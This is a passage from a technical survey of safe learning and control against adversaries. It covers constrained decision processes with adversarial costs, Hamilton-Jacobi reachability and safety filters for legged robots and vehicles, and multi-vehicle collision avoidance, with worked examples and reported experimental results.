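The proof uses Blackwell's theorem again, with the reward, the costs and the opponent's move combined into one vector. The target set contains every average vector whose reward is at least $r_c(q)$ and whose costs are within their limits. This set is convex because $r_c$ is convex. For every $q$, the best permitted reply earns $r^*(q)$, which is at least $r_c(q)$, so the theorem's condition holds. If $r^*$ replaced $r_c$, the target set might not be convex, in which case the theorem would not apply.

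With a single constraint, no continuous function above $r_c$ is attainable. Mannor and colleagues show this with an opponent that plays in long blocks, each with its own mix of actions. The blocks where extra permitted cost would gain the agent the most reward come first. Even an agent that knew the plan could not exceed its limit early and compensate later, because its average cost would be over the limit when the early blocks ended, and this would happen each time the opponent repeated the plan with longer blocks. Staying under the limit early to use more cost later would not help either, because the extra cost gains less reward in later blocks. The agent does best by using exactly its limit in each block, which earns $r_c$.

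In the driving game, the opponent might cut in for 1,000 rounds and then hang back for 1,000. To stay within the limit during the first half, the agent can drive fast in at most half the rounds, averaging a reward of at most 0. In the second half it can earn 1 per round. Its overall average is then 0.5, exactly $r_c(\frac12)$. The proof works only for a single constraint because, with several, there may be no such order of blocks.

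The difficulty arises when both sides influence the costs. If the costs depend only on the agent's own actions, $r^*$ is convex and the agent can attain it in full. Similarly, Yu, Mannor and Shimkin prove in *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes* that when only the rewards vary, an agent can do as well as the best stationary policy chosen in hindsight.

### Opponents with memory in Markov games

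In a Markov game, the opponent's moves also change the state, which makes learning much harder. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) studies two players with opposed interests and no constraints, over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. If the agent sees only the opponent's actions, its regret can be of order $\min(K,2^H)$, even if the game has only a few states and the opponent never changes its policy.

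Learning against a changing opponent is difficult because the opponent may remember the agent's past moves. For example, another robot might clear the aisle only for an agent that has just made a secret sequence of 30 left or right moves. A fixed policy of making those moves succeeds every time, but finding it by trial and error takes about a billion episodes.

If the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, regret measured against policies that depend only on the state and the step can fall to order $\sqrt K$. But real drivers don't reveal their policies. Liu and colleagues prove that even with revealed policies, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve low regret in general, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

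These limits apply to exploiting a weak opponent. Earlier algorithms can learn to secure the value of the game, the most reward the agent can guarantee against the strongest opponent. Treating cost as negative reward lets them bring a single average cost close to the lowest level the agent can guarantee. The agent may still take far too long to learn how much extra reward a lenient opponent would allow.

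Ordinary regret also assumes that the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the agent did. But a driver who stayed behind the agent's car when it was slow might have cut in if it had been fast. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) studies *policy regret*, which includes how the opponent would have responded to a different policy. Learning is again intractable in general, but the paper gives algorithms with policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes for opponents with limited memory whose responses satisfy a consistency condition.

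### Decision processes with changing costs

Most recent work on learning with constraints uses a simpler model, in which one agent faces rewards or costs that may change between episodes. These are called *adversarial* if they can change arbitrarily, whether or not anyone means harm, and *stochastic* if they come from a fixed distribution, as when the second vehicle goes with the same unknown probability at every crossing.

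*Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) and *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) allow the rewards to change but require costs from a fixed distribution. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) covers both fixed-distribution and adversarial costs. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also allows adversarial costs, but its formal model draws the rewards from a fixed distribution. The table shows how total violation and regret grow with the number of episodes $K$, omitting constants and logarithms.

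| Work | Costs | Total violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Fixed distribution | $K^{3/4}$ | Regret $K^{3/4}$ |
| Zuo and Stradi | Fixed distribution | None, with high probability | Regret $\sqrt K$ |
| Stradi and colleagues | Fixed distribution | $\sqrt K$, without offsetting | Regret $\sqrt K$ |
| Stradi and colleagues | Arbitrary | $\sqrt K$, with offsetting | A fraction of the best reward |
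| Zhu and colleagues | Arbitrary | $\sqrt K$, without offsetting | Regret $\sqrt K$ against a weaker benchmark |

"With offsetting" means that an episode below the limit can make up for one above it. All the violations in the table concern an episode's expected cost, so the actual cost of an individual episode can exceed the limit even where the entry is "none".

The last two rows are consistent with the impossibility result because both methods guarantee less reward. Let $\rho$ be the largest margin by which a single policy can satisfy every constraint in every episode, even at its worst state and action. The algorithm of Stradi and colleagues earns at least $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best reward possible without constraints, minus a loss whose average per episode shrinks to zero.

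A simple mixture accounts for this fraction. Suppose an agent follows the best unconstrained policy with probability $\rho/(1+\rho)$ and the safest policy otherwise. With costs scaled so that no action exceeds the limit by more than 1, the expected excess is at most

$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot 1-\frac{1}{1+\rho}\cdot\rho=0 .$$

In the crossing game, $\rho$ is 0.1, so the share is one eleventh. A vehicle that goes in one crossing in 11 behaves almost the same as the fixed worst-case policy, which goes in one in 10. The algorithm's advantage is that it doesn't need a safe policy to start with.

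Zhu and colleagues compare their agent with the best policy that would have satisfied the constraint in every episode, rather than only on average. If the other driver in the driving game cuts in 50% of the time, this policy drives fast in only half the rounds and earns 0.25, compared with 0.5 for $r_c$ and 1 for $r^*$.

Another compromise is to limit how much the opponent changes. In *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024), regret and constraint violation grow with the total amount of change. If the opponent changes completely in every episode, both may grow in proportion to the number of episodes, which would make the guarantee useless.

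The models of Zuo and Stradi, Stradi and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues also keep the transition probabilities fixed. This is a serious restriction because when another agent changes its policy, it usually changes where the learning agent ends up as well as what its actions cost. For example, adversarial costs can represent a driver who makes a junction more dangerous, but not one who forces the agent into another lane.

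### When one violation is fatal

If the total violation is of order $\sqrt K$, the average violation approaches zero as $K$ grows, but the total can still be disastrous. Suppose the chance of a fatal collision at crossing $k$ is $0.1/\sqrt k$. Over 10,000 crossings, the average risk is only 0.2%, but the chance of surviving them all is less than one in 400 million.

Averages are even less informative when safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. If half of $K$ episodes exceed the limit by 1 and the rest stay 1 below it, the net violation is zero, but it is $K/2$ under Zhu and colleagues' measure, which adds up only the excesses. Kolev, Martius and Muehlebach (2023), in *Online Learning under Adversarial Nonlinear Constraints*, point out that one very safe round can offset many violations. Their algorithm makes the violation at round $t$ shrink as $1/\sqrt t$. Among other conditions, this requires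 the constraints to change only by amounts of order $1/t$, which rules out an opponent that behaves well for a year and then attacks.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that the usual goal of vanishing average regret assumes every mistake is recoverable. They multiply the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step and compare the product with the same product for a mentor, such as a safety driver. They require the total difference, not the average, to tend to zero as the number of steps grows.

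An agent cannot learn to stay safe by trial and error, because any action it hasn't tried might be fatal. Even if it can ask a mentor for help, in the worst case it must either keep asking at a rate that never falls to zero or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. It can ask less and less often if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts for itself when its state resembles one it has asked about, and otherwise asks. An adversary could make a dangerous situation look like a familiar one, so the mentor's action in the familiar situation must also be safe in the dangerous one.

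An agent without a mentor can start from a policy that it knows to be safe. Zuo and Stradi build on a rule from *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) that mixes this policy with the one the agent wants to try. With a single limit $d$, the agent uses the known policy with probability

$$\lambda=\frac{w-d}{w-\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is an upper bound on the known policy's expected cost and $w>d$ is the highest plausible cost of the new one. If $w$ is at most $d$, it simply uses the new policy. As the agent gathers data, $w$ falls and the agent can try the new policy more often.

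In the crossing game, the known policy is to yield every time, so $\beta=0$, and the new one is to go every time. At first $w$ is 1, which gives the worst-case policy of $\lambda=0.9$, and the first vehicle goes in 10% of crossings. Suppose the second vehicle then goes in 20% of crossings for a long time. The estimate $w$ falls towards 0.2 and $\lambda$ towards 0.5, so the first vehicle goes about half the time and collides in about 10% of crossings, as the limit allows. The first vehicle is now safe only if the second keeps behaving as it has. If the second vehicle starts to go every time, they collide in half of their crossings until $w$ rises to match.

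## How is safety computed as a game against a worst-case partner?

A vehicle that relies on what it has learned about its partner is in danger from the moment the partner's behavior changes until the vehicle detects the change. If no collision is acceptable, the vehicle must determine before it acts which situations it can still escape, whatever the other driver does next. *Reachability analysis* computes these situations by treating the encounter as a game between an agent that tries to avoid failure and an opponent that tries to cause it, and finding the states from which the agent can always avoid failure.

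### The safety margin and the recursion

The calculation starts from a *safety margin* $g(s)$, a number that is negative exactly when state $s$ is a failure. For two cars, it could be the distance between them minus two metres. The *safety value* $V(s)$ is the smallest margin that will occur from $s$ onwards if the agent acts as well as possible and the other agent as harmfully as possible. It satisfies the recursion

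$$V(s)=\min\Big\{g(s),\;\max_{a}\min_{b}V\big(f(s,a,b)\big)\Big\},$$

where $a$ is the agent's action, $b$ is the other's and $f$ gives the next state. The worst moment of a run comes either now or later, so the formula takes the smaller of the current margin and the best value that the agent can secure for the next state. Nothing is added up, as it is in an expected total cost. Ten near misses count the same as one that is equally close.

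The *safe set* contains the states with $V(s)\ge0$. From each of these states, the agent has an action that keeps it in the set whatever the other agent does, so it can stay there forever.

"Whatever the other agent does" means any action $b$ within a stated range. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) compares this with how engineers certify lifts. A lift certified for 300 kg must carry every load up to that limit, not just 95% of them, but it need not carry heavier loads.

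### A chase

A runner on a straight track is $n$ cells from a refuge, with a pursuer $k$ cells behind. At each step the runner can move one cell or stand still, and the pursuer can move up to two cells. The pursuer catches the runner by drawing level, even on the step when the runner enters the refuge, but cannot catch a runner who gets there first. The margin is $k-1$, which is negative once the gap closes.

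In the refuge the gap no longer changes, so $V(0,k)=k-1$. The other values follow by working backwards. One cell away, the runner does best to run and the pursuer to take two cells, which shortens the gap by one:

$$V(1,k)=\min\{k-1,\;V(0,k-1)\}=k-2 .$$

The same calculation gives $V(2,k)=k-3$ and $V(3,k)=k-4$.

| Cells to the refuge | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 3 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
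| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | caught | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | caught | caught | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | caught | caught | caught | 0 |

The runner is safe exactly when the gap exceeds $n$. If the pursuer can move only one cell per step, the gap stays constant while the runner runs. The value is then $k-1$ at every distance, so any positive gap is enough.

A *safety filter* uses these values to check each action before the agent takes it. Suppose the runner is three cells from the refuge, with a gap of 6 and a value of 2, and wants to stop to tie a shoelace. Pausing for one step reduces the gap to 4 and the value to 0, so the filter allows it. A second pause would make the value negative, so the filter makes the runner move toward the refuge instead.

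### Who sees whose move

In the recursion, the agent commits to an action and the opponent replies after seeing it. Seeing the action can give the opponent an advantage when the limit is on average cost, as in matching pennies, but it makes no difference when the limit must never be broken. If every action of the agent has some reply that leads to failure, randomizing can't guarantee safety, because an opponent who cannot see the action may still guess the right reply, as in the lane without markings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* therefore considers only policies that don't randomize when it computes the safe set.

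If the agent can see the other agent's action before choosing its own, the order of the maximum and minimum reverses, and the safe set can grow but cannot shrink.

The order doesn't matter in the chase, because running is the runner's best action against everything the pursuer might do.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

Cars and drones move continuously, so their state $x$ changes at a rate $f(x,a,b)$ instead of jumping to a next state. As the time steps shrink to zero, the recursion becomes the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation*,

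$$\min\Big\{g(x)-V(x,t),\;\;\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_a\min_b\;\nabla V\cdot f(x,a,b)\Big\}=0,$$

with $V(x,T)=g(x)$ at the final time $T$. The product $\nabla V\cdot f$ is the rate at which the value changes because the state is moving. At each state and time, one of the two terms must be zero. Either the current margin is already the worst, so that $V=g$, or the value stays constant while both sides play their best.

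In *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) let the adversary react to everything the agent has done up to the present moment, but not to what the agent will do later. A positive value means the agent has a successful answer to every such strategy, while a negative value means at least one strategy defeats everything the agent can do. Because the value function may not be differentiable everywhere, Hirsch and colleagues use a generalized notion of solution, under which the equation has exactly one continuous solution. Their results also cover moving obstacles.

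A continuous version of the chase illustrates the equation. The runner's speed $a$ is at most 1, the pursuer's speed $b$ is at most 2, and the margin is the gap $k$. The candidate solution is $V=k-n$. The distance $n$ falls at rate $a$ and the gap changes at rate $a-b$, so the value changes at rate $2a-b$. This rate is zero when both move at full speed, as the equation requires. If the pursuer's top speed is also 1, the solution is $V=k$, which changes at rate $a-b$, again zero at full speed.

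### Why learning needs a discount

A computer can solve the recursion by starting from a guess and applying the formula repeatedly, but the result can depend on the guess. If no margin is ever below −100 and the guess is $V=-100$ everywhere, the right-hand side of the recursion is also −100 everywhere, so the calculation stops immediately without finding any safe states.

Learning algorithms avoid this by using a discounted recursion:

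$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{g(s),\;\max_a\min_b V\big(f(s,a,b)\big)\Big\}.$$

Discounting treats the game as if it might end at every step with probability $1-\gamma$, with the current margin as the result. Each application of the formula then multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so every starting guess converges to the same solution. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* proves that this solution approaches the true safety value as $\gamma$ goes to 1.

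For any smaller $\gamma$, the discounted value errs on the dangerous side. The current margin is never lower than the worst margin still to come, so mixing it in can only raise the value. In the chase, the discounted value is

$$k-1-(\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^n).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a runner five cells from the refuge with a gap of 5 has a discounted value of 0.31 and appears safe, though the pursuer will catch the runner at the door. With $\gamma=0.99$, this mistake first occurs at 14 cells. Discounting therefore hides distant danger, and the designer has to choose $\gamma$ with the longest possible chase in mind.

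### Training a controller against a learned adversary

The usual exact method divides the state space into a grid and solves the equation in every cell. This quickly becomes impossible as the number of state variables grows. For a simulated race car with five state variables, *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) used a grid of about 91 million cells, or roughly 39 values per variable. At the same resolution, a four-legged robot with 36 variables would need more than $10^{57}$ cells.

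ISAACS replaces the grid with three neural networks. The critic estimates the safety value of a state and a pair of actions, the controller outputs the agent's action, and the adversary outputs a disturbance within fixed bounds. Training repeats the following steps.

1. The algorithm picks a starting state and an adversary from a leaderboard of strong past adversaries, favouring those that win most often.
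2. It simulates a game between this adversary and the current controller, and records the states, actions and margins.
3. It moves the critic's estimates closer to the right-hand side of the discounted recursion.
4. It adjusts the adversary to lower the critic's estimate and, less often, the controller to raise it.
5. From time to time, it holds a tournament between current and past versions and updates the leaderboards.

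Updating the controller less often gives the adversary time to respond to each new version, which imitates the adversary's advantage of moving second. The leaderboard stops the controller from learning to beat only the latest adversary.

With only five variables, the exact solution can be computed on a grid and used to check the learned one. The car had to stay on a straight road, avoid five obstacles and not turn sideways, while disturbances pushed on every state variable. The critic wrongly classified states as safe at a rate of 1.4% and as unsafe at a rate of 20.4%. Against the worst-case disturbance from the grid, the learned controller failed from 10.4% of the states that a perfect controller could have survived. The learned solution came close to the exact one with less than a thousandth as many numbers, but it still made errors in a problem this small.

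The learned adversary was also imperfect. In 12% of the states where the learned controller fails against the true worst case, a simulated game against the learned adversary wrongly predicted a safe outcome.

### Making the training converge

Two networks that learn by opposing each other may never settle down. Suppose the controller has one adjustable number $\theta$ and the adversary has one, $\psi$, and the outcome is

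$$J=\theta^2+3\theta\psi+\tfrac12\psi^2 ,$$

which the controller wants to be high and the adversary low. The adversary's best reply is $\psi=-3\theta$, which leaves $J=-3.5\,\theta^2$, so the controller should choose $\theta=0$. But if both sides keep making small improvements at the same speed, they spiral away from zero. If the adversary learns more than twice as fast as the controller, they spiral towards it.

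In *MAGICS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) build on this effect. Their adversary learns faster than the controller, and the critic's updates account for how both will respond. They prove that training converges to a *local minimax equilibrium* if it starts close enough to one. At such a point, no small change to the adversary's policy would do more harm, and no small change to the controller would help once the adversary had adjusted. The resulting controllers were more robust than those from earlier methods in tests that included tugging at a real four-legged robot.

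The proof guarantees convergence only to a local solution, which is an important limitation. The adversary could still settle on a push from the left that no slight variation would make more harmful, even though a push from the right would knock the robot over.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* gives a stronger proof for a simpler problem, with finitely many states and actions and deterministic transitions. Its method, *dual policy iteration*, alternates between a safety policy and a task policy, as Li and Azizan's algorithm for teams does, but optimizes both against a worst-case adversary. The safe set never shrinks between rounds, and both policies converge to optimal policies for the discounted recursion.

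This also avoids having to find one penalty weight that handles both the worst case for reward and the worst case for harm. The constraint becomes a list of allowed actions in each state, so the two worst cases never have to be traded off against each other. The version with neural networks goes back to penalizing violations, as Li and Azizan's practical algorithm does.

That version satisfied its constraints in three simulated tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, driving a race car and walking), while methods trained without a safety adversary violated them under attack. However, the attacks came from the same adversary the algorithm had trained with. A better test would train a new adversary against the finished controller.

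### Checking each action by simulation

Nguyen and colleagues ran such a test on a *gameplay filter*, which adds a further check while the robot is running. Before the robot acts, the filter simulates the robot taking the proposed action once and then switching to its learned safety controller, with the learned adversary attacking throughout. The filter allows the action only if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance within a fixed number of steps without falling. Otherwise, the safety controller takes over.

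The stable stance corresponds to the refuge in the chase. If the filter checked only that nothing went wrong in the next few steps, it would miss later failures. A runner three cells from the refuge with a gap of 3 is still free after two steps, but the pursuer catches it on the third. Because the simulation must reach the refuge, a short look-ahead makes the filter too cautious rather than too optimistic. In simulated tests, Nguyen and colleagues' filter prevented every fall even when it looked only ten steps ahead.

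They then tried the filter on two real four-legged robots, tugging on them as they walked. In training, they had assumed forces of up to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg. The table gives the results for one robot, a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40, with ten runs in each condition.

| | Runs without a fall, tugging | Tugs withstood | Runs without a fall, rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 | 53 of 56 | 10 |
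| Filter based on the critic alone | 4 | 22 of 28 | 5 |
| No filter | 0 | 6 of 16 | 5 |

In the runs where the gameplay filter failed, the lowest peak force was 52.7 newtons, just above the limit. The ten runs on rough ground are encouraging because training had not included rough ground. The filter also slowed the robot, which took 41 seconds to reach the goal on rough ground, compared with 16 seconds for the unfiltered robot when it didn't fall. On the second robot, a Unitree Go2, the filter prevented a fall in eight runs out of ten, compared with seven for the manufacturer's walking controller.

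A gameplay filter can fail when an adversary is trained to defeat it. In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary against the finished filter and played 1,000 games. The robot stayed up in only 3% of them, compared with 84% to 89% against random forces.

Nobody can compute the true safe set for 36 variables, so some of these games may have been unwinnable. Still, the comparison shows that random testing reveals little about how a system will fare against an intelligent opponent. A random force seldom combines the worst strength, direction and timing, and the chance that it does falls exponentially as the number of things to choose grows. Nguyen and colleagues advise against relying on the method alone where a failure would be catastrophic.

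### Intervening earlier and more gently

A filter that lets everything pass until the last moment leaves no room for errors in the learned value. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, make the filter intervene gradually. It picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

$$\min_b V\big(f(s,a,b)\big)\ge\beta\big(V(s)\big),$$

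where $\beta$ is an increasing function with $\beta(0)=0$ and $\beta(r)\le r$. It determines how much of the current safety value the agent has to keep in one step. A function $V$ for which such an action always exists is called a *robust control barrier function*.

Suppose the continuous chase has a safety value of 2 and $\beta(r)=r/2$, and the runner wants to stand still. A last-moment filter allows this for one unit of time and then requires full speed. The gradual filter requires at least half speed in the first unit, three quarters in the second and seven eighths in the third.

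Oh and colleagues prove that the exact safety value is always a robust control barrier function and that the filter then protects the whole safe set. For complicated robots, they learn the value by adversarial training. They also train a second adversary against many different controllers so it can respond to whatever action the filter is evaluating.

In 50 trials with a simulated four-legged robot under forces of up to 50 newtons, the robot never fell with the gradual filter. It avoided a fall in 38% of trials with a last-moment filter and in 16% with no filter. But the attacks came from the same learned adversary that the gradual filter uses for its predictions, so those predictions matched the attacks exactly. Oh and colleagues prove only that the learned filter is robust to adversaries similar to this one.

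Their other experiment is smaller but gives better evidence. For a pendulum with only two state variables, they computed the most damaging disturbance against each finished filter on a grid. All 20 runs with the learned filter stayed safe, even though they started near the edge of its safe set. That set was almost as large as the exact one.

### When the learned adversary misses the worst case

A filter that simulates a poor controller intervenes too often, because it predicts failures that a better controller would avoid. Simulating a poor adversary has the opposite effect, and the filter may allow an action that leads to failure. Suppose the learned pursuer in the chase has learned to move only one cell per step. From a gap of 3 and a distance of 3, the simulation shows the runner arriving safely, but a real pursuer who moves two cells per step catches the runner at the door.

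Hsu and colleagues therefore keep the learned controller in their filter but replace the learned adversary with every disturbance in the allowed range. The filter simulates the path the car would take without disturbances. It then computes a tube around this path that contains every position the disturbances could push the car to. It allows the action only if the whole tube avoids failure. In the chase, a runner with a gap of 4 and a distance of 3 could have a gap of 3 to 5 after one step, 2 to 6 after two and 1 to 7 on arrival. The gap is always positive, so the runner is safe whatever the pursuer does.

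If the check succeeds, a theorem guarantees safety for one step more than the filter looks ahead, regardless of how well the networks have learned. The guarantee lasts forever if the tube ends in a region where the car can stay safely, such as the refuge.

Hsu and colleagues tested each filter on the race car against the true worst-case disturbance, from 395 starting states. The tube filter with a look-ahead of 50 steps kept the car safe every time. A filter that simulated one game against the learned adversary was safe in 99% of runs, and one that used only the sign of the critic's estimate was safe in 94%. Requiring the estimate to be at least 0.05 raised the critic filter to 100%, but finding that threshold took trial and error. The learned controller could stay safe from all 395 starting states, so the comparison excludes the controller's own failures.

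The tube makes the filter intervene more often than the exact solution would. It also relies on a linear approximation of the car's motion. In the experiment, Hsu and colleagues allowed for the approximation error by enlarging the disturbances by 5%, which is reasonable but not proven to cover the error.

Statistical verification gives a weaker guarantee but works for larger systems. If an engineer draws starting states at random and sees no failure in $N$ independent runs, the failure rate is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. The 50 clean trials that Oh and colleagues ran on their robot therefore show only that the rate is below about 6%, and establishing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials. Oh and colleagues suggest *conformal prediction*, which uses such tests to calibrate the learned value. In outline, the engineer records the learned value at each starting state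 that led to a failure and raises the threshold for "safe" until nearly all of those states fall below it.

A guarantee of this kind holds only for starting states drawn in the same way and for the adversary in the tests.

### When the model is wrong

Even the exact solution protects the agent only against behaviour the model allows. If the pursuer can move three cells per step, faster than the model assumes, the model still gives a safety value of 0 to a runner three cells from the refuge with a gap of 4, but the pursuer draws level after two steps. More computing power would not reveal the mistake, because the solution to the modelled game is correct.

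The model is least reliable when it is learned. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains a safety filter inside a *world model*, a network that predicts how a situation will develop. The adversary disturbs the predictions, so the controller learns to cope with some error in them. Each simulated run ends when it reaches a situation that the training data do not support, because the model's predictions would be unreliable there. This prevents the filter from learning from those predictions, but the filter also never practises against a manoeuvre unlike anything in the data.

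Most of the adversaries in these experiments represent wind, pushes and modelling errors. Another vehicle can do much more than a 50-newton tug, so a designer who wants protection from it has to account for everything it can physically do, which shrinks the safe set. For example, a runner who prepares for a pursuer that moves three cells per step needs a gap of more than $2n$ instead of $n$.

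## Does safety against one adversary extend to many?

An agent stands on a straight track with one pursuer 3 metres to its left and another 3 metres to its right. All three can move at up to 1 m/s, and a pursuer catches the agent by reaching it. The agent can evade either pursuer alone forever by running away from it at full speed. But if both pursuers close in at full speed, they meet after 3 seconds and will have caught the agent by then.

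An agent can therefore be safe from each adversary separately and have no defence against the two together. Let $g_L$ and $g_R$ be the gaps to the left and right. Each pursuer on its own is harmless as long as its gap is positive. Together they shrink the space between them at 2 m/s, so the agent can stay free for $T$ seconds only if

$$g_L+g_R>2T .$$

No starting gaps satisfy this for every $T$. However far away the pursuers start, the agent between them is never safe for ever.

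A safety filter that checks each pair separately would detect the trap too late. Suppose everyone moves in steps of one metre and the agent tries to stand still. Both checks allow this when the gaps are 3 metres, and again when they have fallen to 2. When the gaps reach 1 metre, the check on the left pursuer permits only a step to the right and the check on the right pursuer permits only a step to the left, so no action passes both.

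### Conflicts without an enemy, and with only one

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "leaky corner" for states that belong to every pairwise safe set but not to the joint one. Agents in these states can come into conflict even when none is hostile. In the paper's example, three air taxis, which cannot stop in flight, come too close even though each is trying to keep clear and any two of them could avoid each other by cooperating.

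A single hostile agent can also cause harm by making other agents collide. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) studies a pursuer and two evaders, in which the pursuer wins by hitting either evader or by making them hit each other as they dodge. *DeepReach* (2020), which introduced a way of learning safety values with a neural network, also solves a game with one pursuer and two evaders. The set of unsafe states in such a game is typically larger than the union of the pairwise unsafe sets, so a designer who considers only pairs of agents will underestimate the danger.

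### The size of the joint problem

In principle, the recursion for one adversary also works for several if the minimum covers every combination of their actions, but the number of states quickly makes it impractical. Two vehicles driving at constant speed on a plane can be described by three numbers, two for relative position and one for relative heading. With 100 grid points per dimension, the grid has a million points. Six vehicles, described relative to one of them, need 15 numbers, so the grid has $10^{30}$ points. A computer that handled a billion points per second would take about 30 trillion years to go through it once. The six vehicles form only 15 pairs, so a separate grid for each pair would require 15 million points in total.

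*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) treats even a three-vehicle problem, which has nine state variables, as too large for grid methods. Neural networks can handle nine dimensions, but less accurately than three. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) checked a learned safe set for three vehicles that all try to avoid each other and found that it included states leading to a collision. Correcting the set made it 26% smaller, compared with 0% and 10% for two three-dimensional problems. On another version of the three-vehicle problem, *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes* (2024) reports an average recoverable volume of 62.3% for DeepReach after verification.

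Most practical methods therefore start from pairs and add an assumption that keeps the pairs from conflicting.

### Deciding who avoids whom

*Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* (Chen, Shih and Tomlin, 2016) builds on a pairwise solution in which two vehicles stay apart if either one takes the best evasive action in time, whatever the other does. The other vehicle is then free to avoid somebody else, but a vehicle evading one neighbour is not guaranteed to avoid a second. An integer program over yes-or-no choices assigns each vehicle at most one neighbour to avoid and never makes two vehicles avoid each other.

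Counting shows how far this can go. $N$ vehicles form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs but can carry out only $N$ avoidances, and

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\le N \quad\text{only if}\quad N\le 3 .$$

When each vehicle is assigned one other to avoid, three vehicles can cover all three of their pairs. The first avoids the second, the second avoids the third and the third avoids the first. Chen and colleagues prove that this keeps all three apart if each starts safe from the one it has to avoid. The proof does not extend to four vehicles, which have six pairs and only four avoidances. In 200 random simulations for each group size from three to eight, the method still did much better than having every vehicle avoid its most urgent threat. Under that simpler rule, two vehicles often avoided each other, which left another pair uncovered.

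The simulations had no hostile vehicles, and the guarantee would not hold if there were one. If one vehicle of three ignores its assignment, the other two can carry out only two avoidances in total, which leaves one of the three pairs unprotected. *Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* (2021) extends the guarantee to any number of vehicles by dividing them into teams, but it also requires them to cooperate.

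### Planning for one intruder at a time

*Safe and Resilient Multi-vehicle Trajectory Planning Under Adversarial Intruder* (Bansal, Chen and Tomlin, 2017) avoids the joint problem by ranking the drones. The top-ranked drone plans its route as if it were alone, and every other drone treats those ranked above it as moving obstacles. Each plan involves the state of only one drone, so computation grows linearly with the number of drones.

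They then add an intruder that may be hostile. At most one intruder is present at any time, it is removed within 10 seconds, and the planner knows how it can move. Safety depends largely on the time limit. On the straight track, no gaps, however large, protect the agent forever, but gaps that add up to more than 20 metres protect it for 10 seconds, even from two pursuers.

Each drone has a region around it in which the intruder would force it to dodge. The planner spaces the drones so that the intruder needs at least 3⅓ seconds to get from one region to the next. An intruder that appears at the edge of one region can disturb that drone at once, another after 3⅓ seconds and a third after 6⅔. It can't reach a fourth before its 10 seconds run out, so at most three drones need new routes afterwards, however many are flying.

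Bansal and colleagues simulated 50 drones over San Francisco in moderate wind. A joint calculation for all 50 would have had 150 dimensions. The drones could avoid an intruder if they detected it 100 metres away, and computing new routes for three of them would take less than 30 seconds on two graphics processors. In an earlier approach, *Robust Sequential Path Planning Under Disturbances and Adversarial Intruder* (2016), computation grew with the square of the number of vehicles when there was an intruder.

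This is a worst-case guarantee against a hostile agent, but it requires a lot of empty airspace and depends on the other 49 drones keeping to their ranks. With two intruders at once, the argument about travel times no longer holds. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that an arbitrary number of intruders would bring back the joint problem, because each drone would have to consider its own state together with those of all the intruders.

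### Keeping all but one neighbour at a distance

Choi and colleagues try to keep vehicles out of leaky corners with a learned policy that steers each vehicle away from places where several others are close. If some get close anyway, a filter changes the vehicle's action to avoid the neighbour with the lowest pairwise safety value. The pairwise values are computed over four state dimensions for drones and five for air taxis, which is few enough to compute on a grid.

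The policy's training is based on a proof that an agent can avoid all its neighbours if every pair could still escape by cooperating and at most one neighbour is near enough to force a collision on its own. The proof assumes that the agent and this neighbour cooperate and that the others stay away from the agent whatever it does, but a hostile one among them could fly in. Even if every vehicle complies, the neighbours' manoeuvres may interfere with one another, so Choi and colleagues claim a formal guarantee only for pairs.

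The results with compliant vehicles are good. In a simulation with eight drones, the method had no near-collisions, while two rival methods had drones too close together in 9.1% and 8.8% of the recorded data. Three real drones passed through shared waypoints in 13 seconds, compared with 25 for a policy trained without the filter. For air taxis, the safety advantage depended on the traffic. When eight of them merged into one corridor, near-collisions made up 0.021% of the data, compared with 0.055% for a policy trained without regard to safety. When 16 flew through crossing corridors, the figures were nearly the same, at 0.056% and 0.058%, though trips were a third shorter with the method.

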